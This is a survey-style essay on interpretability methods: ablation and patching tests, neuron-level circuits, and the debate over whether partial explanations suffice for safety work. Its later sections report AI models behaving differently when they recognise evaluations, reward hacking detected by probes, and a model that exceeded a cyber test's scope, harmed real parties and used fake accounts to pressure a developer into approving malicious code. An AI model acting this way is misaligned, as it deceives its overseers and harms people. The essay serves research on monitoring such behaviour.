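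To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. They propose doing the same for a narrow set of inputs that matters for safety, such as those involving refusal or deception.

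## The case that a sufficient set shows only one route

The main objection to treating a small sufficient set of features as a behavior's location is that the model may have other routes to the same behavior.

### Two routes and a cap

Suppose that two parts of a model, A and B, can each add 3 to the score for the right answer, and that the output cannot go above 3:

$$m = \min(3,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 3 .$$

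The intact model scores 3, and it scores 0 with both A and B ablated. A circuit containing only A also scores 3, so its faithfulness is $(3-0)/(3-0) = 1$. A researcher who found B first would get the same perfect score for a different circuit. Removing A from the full model leaves the score at 3 because B still supplies it, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

The incompleteness score shows the problem. Removing A from the circuit {A} leaves nothing, so the behavior's score falls to 0, but removing A from the full model leaves that score at 3. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3, which equals the behavior's full score.

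The keep-only test does not detect B because of the cap. Without the cap, the full model would score 6 and A alone would score 3, and the researcher would see from the faithfulness of 0.5 that half of the behavior was missing.

Suppose instead that B contributes nothing unless A is removed. Every score above stays the same, so these ablation tests cannot distinguish a route that the model always uses from one that it uses only when damaged. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record B's output in an intact run, where it is 3 if B always contributes and 0 if B is only a backup. Real models contain backups like this, including the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

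SAE features can be redundant too. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chat-model personas, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior already known to be tied to it. The researchers' explanation is that several features can carry the same behavior, so the others remain when one is removed. They steered with features instead, because adding a signal works no matter how many other features carry the behavior. Steering is therefore a good way to find out what a feature does, but it cannot show that the feature is the only carrier.

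### Sycophancy that survives the removal

The study of sycophancy by Jain and colleagues is one of the clearest cases where the two tests give different results. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 948 situations and ran Gemma-2-9B-it on each under a neutral persona and three sycophantic ones (warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding). The situation was identical across personas, so subtracting the neutral activation from each sycophantic persona's activation removed most of the situation's contribution. This step matters because activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

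The sufficiency test kept only the part of a persona's average difference that lay along the top eight directions from a principal component analysis, and added it to neutral runs at layer 18. Although the subspace has eight dimensions, the intervention adds one fixed vector per persona, so it is a form of steering. The necessity test ran the persona itself and erased its top directions at the last token of the prompt.

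| Persona | Share of the shift recovered by adding 8 directions at layer 18 (mean ± standard deviation) | Necessity of 32 directions at layer 18 | Necessity of 32 directions at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.0008 | 0.063 |
| Approval-seeking | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 0.0025 | 0.012 |

Jain and colleagues highlight necessity figures from a different layer and a larger set of directions than the sufficiency figures. This mismatch doesn't help the location view, because erasing 32 directions should do more damage than erasing eight, and the necessity scores are even lower at layer 18, where the sufficiency test was run.

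The sufficiency results are less reliable than the averages suggest. Only the approval-seeking figure is consistent. The other personas have standard deviations above 2, so many of their individual results must have fallen well outside the range from 0 to 1. The conflict-avoiding average also drops from 1.53 with four directions to 0.12 with sixteen, and the researchers call it unreliable.

Their study of attention heads gives a separate reason to doubt that a signal captured by a few directions comes from a small part of the model. They ablated 96 heads one at a time. For 26 of them, the ablation disrupted the warm persona at least 1.5 times as much as the other two personas. No head was selective in this way for the approval-seeking persona, even though its directions were the best at inducing the behavior. So a few directions can be enough to turn on a behavior even when the computation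 behind it runs through heads that serve many purposes.

### What the low scores leave open

It is tempting to read a necessity score of 0.063 as saying that 94% of the sycophancy remained. The score doesn't measure that. It compares how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{ablate}} - \text{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{full}} - \text{KL}_{\text{random}}} .$$

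Here $\text{KL}_{\text{ablate}}$ is the change in output from erasing the chosen directions, $\text{KL}_{\text{random}}$ is the change from erasing the same number of random ones, and $\text{KL}_{\text{full}}$ is the change from setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing a layer removes much more than sycophancy. If zeroing changes the output by 2.0 and switching from the sycophantic persona to the neutral one changes it by only 0.1, then erasing the persona completely could score as little as 0.05.

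Other results in the study support this concern. By layer 40, near the end of the model, the predictions under the warm persona differed from the neutral ones by a KL divergence of just 0.11. Ablating ten heads together in another experiment produced a divergence of 0.070, which Jain and colleagues put at 4.4% of the full-layer effect, so the full effect would be about 1.6. On that scale, a necessity score of 0.063 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.10, nearly the entire difference between the warm and neutral personas. For the approval-seeking persona, the same calculation gives about 0.03, compared with a total difference from neutral of 0.10. These are rough estimates that combine separate experiments, and a change of the right size may not move the predictions toward neutral. Still, they show that a tiny necessity score is compatible with a large effect on the behavior.

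The choice of directions also matters. Switching to independent component analysis, which separates statistically independent signals instead of picking the largest ones, raised the score for the approval-seeking persona from 0.008 to 0.068.

Later heads could also undo the removal by attending again to the persona's description earlier in the prompt. One head at layer 22 attended more to that description whenever any of the three sycophantic personas was active. The score could therefore stay low because of this second look at the description, rather than because the model has a second circuit for sycophancy.

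A fairer test would erase the same directions in both experiments, at every layer from 18 onward and at every token, including the tokens of the reply. It would then let the model write full answers and score the sycophancy in them. Jain and colleagues already have a suitable scale, a rating by another language model on which the approval-seeking persona averages 0.940 and the neutral one 0.353. If the removal brought the approval-seeking persona down to 0.60, the share of sycophancy remaining would be

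$$\frac{0.60 - 0.353}{0.940 - 0.353} = 0.42 .$$

The test would also need a control with random directions and a check that the model could still do other things.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows that much of this can be done in practice. The researchers erased one direction at all 80 layers of a model and counted how many of 50 replies "derailed", the behavior under study. The count fell from 21 to 9 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Erasing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The two halves used directions fitted to different data, but these had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the search found much the same direction each time. Between about a fifth and two-fifths of the derailed replies survived, and reporting that fraction is far more informative than reporting a necessity score of 0.06.

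The tests can also disagree in the opposite way, with a removal test finding a few parts that a behavior depends on but no small circuit that performs it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studies how models that process images and text judge whether one object is to the left or right of another. Ablating up to four heads eliminated the behavior, but the researchers found no small set of heads that could restore it alone. On some datasets, ablating one or two heads reversed the model's answers, and ablating more brought the score back up to zero.

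### A patch that creates its own route

A sufficiency test can miss other routes, and it can also mislead by succeeding through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this second problem happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component.

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher takes the activation $h$ on one input and replaces only its component along $v$ with the value from another input's activation $h'$:

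$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v .$$

Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

Unit 3 holds the input $x$ and passes it to the output. Unit 1 also holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but is 0 for every input. Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching unit 3 would give the same output, but here unit 3 still holds 1. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in unit 1 between the two inputs to make unit 2 nonzero.

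Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. One group of heads writes a signal about which name comes first, and the name movers read it. An MLP between them contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers searched this MLP's neurons with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's answer when patched. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction, increased the logit difference by 8%, slightly strengthening the correct answer.

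By contrast, a direction in the residual stream passed all of these checks. Patching it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. Patching only the part that the name movers could read removed 127.5%, and patching the whole stream at that point removed 123.6%.

Such an illusion can easily arise in an MLP. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on its output. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training had stored a useful signal there.

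They reported a similar result for facts. In GPT2-XL, patching one direction in an MLP made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. This may explain why earlier researchers could successfully edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can also include a disconnected part. They argue that even unit 3 in the copying network would fail the test. Removing the disconnected part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and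 patching along that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes the hidden activation $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output 5, so unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes too, because only one direction affects this network's output. The toy example shows how a patch can mislead, but not whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

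Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that moves the log-odds halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also point out that each factual-recall direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one answer, and there's no reason to expect it to work on other pairs.

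The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, a direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases and a direction in the MLP changed it in 4%, close to the original results. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no general definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out. They think such cancellation is unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights.

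Directions found without gradient descent can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network with two classes of input and added the difference between the class averages, the basic method behind many steering vectors. This changed the network's decision on both inputs they tried. On one, the whole effect came from a unit that is inactive for every natural member of either class. They call such parts hidden pathways, and argue that whether one matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

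In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often interventions use such pathways. They planted units in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and ensured that the units stayed inactive on every test prompt. They could switch these units off, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted units in 81% to 100% of its successes when those units were easy to detect. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. An optimizer that searches for any direction that works will often find one that uses such a pathway if one exists.

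Liu and Chen tested whether models without planted units contain many such shortcuts. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on unnatural activity. The main exception was subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes looked suspicious when they barred it from the most obvious directions.

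This is fairly reassuring, but the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of values was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their usual range. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend working because they expect fewer illusions. Liu and Chen's low rate therefore doesn't show that directions inside MLPs are free of such illusions.

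### Does an unused route belong to the explanation?

Those who equate sufficiency with location can reasonably reply that if B does nothing in the intact model, then A is how the model produces the answer. B's ability to take over is a fact about a damaged model, so an explanation of the intact one need not include it. The work on hidden pathways supports this reply. Makelov and colleagues dismiss the MLP direction because the unpatched model does not use it, and the same standard would exclude an idle backup.

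The skeptics' best answer is that the two kinds of route become active under different conditions. A hidden pathway needs activation values that natural inputs do not produce. An idle backup needs only an ordinary input and the loss of A, which is what happens when someone removes A to delete a behavior. A different prompt could also bring B into use, even with A intact. For example, after its refusal direction was removed, Llama 2 refused far more harmful requests with its default system prompt than without it.

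A useful standard for whether a part can produce a behavior counts only the routes that can produce it on natural inputs, whether or not other parts have been removed. If any artificial activation value counted, no behavior could ever be located, because an optimizer can find a direction that works even in an MLP with random weights.

Anyone claiming that A fully explains the model's normal behavior would have to record the other candidate routes in runs of the intact model and find them inactive, on a range of inputs as broad as the claim. They would also have to show that A's success did not depend on unnatural activity in later layers. Even this evidence would not guarantee that removing A would remove the behavior. To establish that, they would have to remove A and measure the behavior itself.

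A low necessity score does not establish a second route, since the removal may have been too weak or the scale too coarse. To establish one, skeptics would have to identify the parts that carry the behavior when A is gone, and show that those parts respond to natural inputs and that removing them along with A ends the behavior. Jain and colleagues have not yet done this for sycophancy, so their results are good evidence against a bottleneck at one layer and token, but much weaker evidence for a separate route.

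## The case for describing behaviors in the model's own neurons

Researchers have to compute refusal directions and SAE features from a model's activations before they can test them. According to a view that became prominent in 2026, this step is usually a mistake. Neurons are parts of the model itself, but a learned dictionary only approximates the model, so a circuit made of its features partly describes the approximation. If a behavior is about as compact in neurons as in learned features, using the dictionary introduces error with little benefit.

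The obvious objection to using neurons is that a single neuron often fires on unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to feature dictionaries. Supporters of neurons now dispute how often this happens and how much it matters.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream $x$:

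$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are learned vectors. SiLU is close to zero when its input is very negative and close to the input when it is large and positive, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor sets the sign. The whole layer then adds

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

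to the stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector for neuron $i$, one column of the layer's last matrix. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. An activation of 2 adds $2w_i$ and an activation of $-2$ subtracts it, so researchers often describe a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately.

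Unlike an SAE's reconstruction, this sum has no leftover term, so a full list of neuron activations accounts for the MLP's entire output. A circuit of 200 neurons loses part of this advantage because it omits hundreds of thousands of others, and researchers still need an ablation test to show that those don't matter. But they can study the omitted neurons in the same way as the ones in the circuit, whereas an SAE's leftover term is a vector with no known structure.

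Some transcoder features may be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of them line up with one neuron in both their input and output directions, and that their activations track that neuron's. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as readable as transcoder features. The remaining features represented many interpretable concepts that the neurons' own output vectors do not, but they did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A transcoder may be better at suggesting what a model represents than at showing how it computes.

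### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between features and neurons used the wrong neurons. In one such comparison, Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons for verb agreement, which seemed to settle the matter in favor of features. These comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the last matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations $a_i$. The nonlinearity acts on each $a_i$ separately, so training may favor putting meaningful quantities there. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the output's coordinates, because one could rotate them and adjust the matrices that use the residual stream without changing the model's behavior.

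They tested this on the same subject-verb agreement benchmark, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has four sentence templates, from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars", and pairs each sentence with a version in which the subject changes between singular and plural. For each template, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it. The score was again a logit difference, this time between the two verb forms. They ranked the candidate parts by attribution and ran the keep-only test with mean ablation on circuits of many sizes.

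With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The remaining gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, the relevance-propagation method that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had used on this task.

For each input, RelP freezes the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the gating part of SiLU at their actual values. A gated neuron then becomes $a = s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$ with $s$ constant. Doubling $x$ quadruples this activation, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives

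$$x \cdot \nabla_x a = 2a ,$$

so an ordinary gradient method would count every path through an MLP twice. If $g \cdot x = 2$, $u \cdot x = 3$ and $s = 0.88$, the activation is 5.28 but the attribution is 10.56. RelP halves the gradient at this step, which makes the scores add up to the total. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this setup.

About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating those same neurons removed nearly all of the behavior. SAE circuits needed a similar number of parts, even though they could include the reconstruction error as a part. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is fewer than one in 2,000. The number of distinct neurons is probably lower, because the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two parts.

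The result was similar in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to SAE features. It also held when the researchers removed the paired sentences from the search and scored each neuron against a baseline of zero. There, with integrated gradients, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than any alternative. This matters for safety research because nobody has neat sentence pairs for a behavior like deception. But verb agreement is a simple grammatical choice between two words, and neurons may not give equally compact circuits for refusal.

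A circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves out the attention heads that move information between words. In "The secretaries near the cars", the information that the subject is plural is at "secretaries", but the model has to use it at "cars", where it predicts the verb. The 500-part circuit that Arora and colleagues examined for such sentences had middle-layer neurons at the subject and the preposition that respond to plural nouns, and late-layer neurons at the last word that respond to verb forms. An MLP-only circuit therefore describes only what happens before and after the information moves.

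The search also freezes the attention patterns, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where heads attend. This may matter little for steered refusal, which Cheng and colleagues found works mostly by changing what heads copy, but it may matter a great deal for the withheld answers that Goel and colleagues traced to attention scores. Supporters of neurons can fairly reply that transcoder circuits have the same gap, because a transcoder replaces only MLPs, and that Arora and colleagues ran their final tests on the original model with nothing frozen.

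### How readable the circuits are

A small circuit explains little if nobody can read it. To check readability, Arora and colleagues repeated a case study by Lindsey and colleagues, who had used transcoder features to trace how a model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the search found 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups matched the categories in the earlier study, which used a different model and a different kind of component. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons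 made the model name another state's capital. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

The steering results are good evidence that these neurons do roughly what their labels suggest, but weaker evidence about the whole circuit. The six-group account covers only 9% of the neurons the search found, and people chose those neurons because they were readable. The researchers had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task. That makes sense for finding what is particular to state capitals, but the model may still need those neurons to answer.

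Connections are harder to interpret than neurons. On verb agreement, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed around 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too numerous for a person to interpret easily. They later built a system to automate this work, which groups the neurons in a circuit and describes the groups.

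### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can be compact units, but their result doesn't explain why so many neurons looked meaningless. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers an explanation in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

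Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarized *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another example, a car feature appeared to spread across several dog neurons, seemingly so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron does. It was the only such circuit the original researchers had published, and Cammarata knows of no other since.

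The essay also reports new experiments on InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as superposition would predict.

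For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on neighboring ones during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

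The essay acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. The idea that neurons grow into neighboring territory also makes it easy to invent explanations, because a person who knows both uses of a neuron can often think of a link between them. Watching the neuron develop during training is a better check. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, since a researcher could name the job of nearly every neuron and still not know how they work together.

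Even if Cammarata is right about superposition, neurons might be the wrong units, since they can mix concepts without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this can happen when concepts don't line up with single neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere and there is no superposition, but each neuron responds to both concepts. A dictionary could find the two directions, while a list of neurons would not separate the concepts.

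Superposition might also exist in some parts of a model and not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Compression is certainly more necessary in the stream, since in Llama 3.1 8B about 459,000 neurons write to only 4,096 dimensions. On this view, a refusal direction in the stream could be the sum of many readable contributions, and describing the behavior would mean finding the neurons that write to that direction.

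### How much a short description leaves out

Predicting what a neuron will do is a better test than deciding whether two of its uses are related. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Then they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. The agents could also write text that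 made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive because it requires knowing what drives the neuron. Random text is an easier comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with any given topic. The simulation also worked on strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues find account for most of a neuron's influence. They also find that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

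The 73% figure also limits the claim that neurons leave no error. The neurons add up exactly to the MLP's output, but a description of a neuron is an approximation, and so is a model without its weak activations. Working with neurons moves the error from the choice of parts to the account of what the parts do. The explanation is still inexact, but this is an improvement because the researcher can always go back to the real neuron.

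The sparsity figure has a more direct problem. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert in each layer untouched, though it processes every token. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that to 12%.

They also measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is consistent with the 200 neurons found for verb agreement, because those account for the choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 have to support everything involved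 in predicting a token. But the increase suggests that the full list of neurons behind a model's output gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is readable. inneratom-ai plan to test Cammarata's 90% estimate next.

### Facts that run through many neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship program for outside researchers, gives a different view of polysemanticity by examining what a neuron adds as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its automated description covers only when it activates and doesn't mention the name.

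Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. So a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect. But the neuron is not specific to one fact, so ablating the "John" neuron to remove the Gospel answer would also weaken the answer about the password tool.

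Shone and Dunlap's findings on facts bear most directly on whether a behavior can be located in a few parts of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled the fact through several such paths. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

This weakens the usual reason for wanting a small set, the assumption that a distributed mechanism can't be understood. It also supports the skeptics, because a handful of neurons might cover only one of a fact's paths. Locating the fact would require listing the neurons on every path and the attention heads that connect them. Shone and Dunlap have begun using neurons for safety work such as auditing and unlearning, where an incomplete list could leave a dangerous capability in place.

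## The case that partial explanations are enough for safety work

Researchers may be able to stop a model from misbehaving without knowing every way the misbehavior could arise. The pragmatic camp therefore thinks most detection, diagnosis and correction doesn't require fully locating a behavior. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved toward this view, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

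### Why DeepMind's team stopped aiming for full reverse-engineering

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained why the DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. SAEs left a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away, and bigger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. Self-repair, the partial recovery of a behavior after ablation, made causal experiments hard to interpret. Models had also started to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which existing techniques handled badly.

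They broadly think that a network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behavior, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They think the field's successes came from the readable part, and they are content to leave the tail unexplained. That amounts to giving up on knowing where a behavior is located, since some of the parts that can produce it may be in the tail.

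The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how small the reconstruction error was for a given number of active features. In hindsight they think they learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were often poor.

Nanda and colleagues now tie each project to a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for a goal involving future models. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. A successful prediction also counts, such as the prediction that erasing the refusal direction would make a model comply with harmful requests. Proxy tasks can mislead, and Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions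 such as "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

Proponents' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misbehavior on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well on them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. SAEs did not work better than this vector, and nobody needed to find the circuit that recognizes a test.

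Nanda and colleagues still consider reverse-engineering one bet among several, but want to judge it by practical results instead of approximation error. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard crowds out work aimed at understanding. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if it has to beat methods that need fewer on the same metric, only the work that does well on that metric will survive. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but expect researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it.

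### Why Anthropic's team turned to monitoring and incidents

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers were still trying to lay a foundation for the field. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, named superposition as the main obstacle they hoped to overcome. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have since shifted substantially. Its main long-term project had been to decompose whole models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

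One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to its computation. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as this trend continues, so Lindsey wants better monitors that read activations.

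Safety monitors need a signal that reliably accompanies a behavior, but they can work without anyone knowing which parts of the model produced the behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In the October issue of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a tool that uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts at intermediate layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates activations into text, which has revealed a model's unstated awareness that it was being evaluated.

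The other reason is that Claude models have caused real incidents, and Anthropic needs to work out why. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code.

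Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and several similar ones to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two describe how the models behave, and may be enough to guide a change in training even though they don't identify any part of the network.

### Gao's defense of full understanding

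Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the pragmatic turn within days of the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A proper debugger can show the programmer several false assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help most when outward behavior can't distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming (hiding its real aims).

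Gao also argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) will probably look very different from current models, and that a fix nobody understands can stop working without anyone knowing why. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

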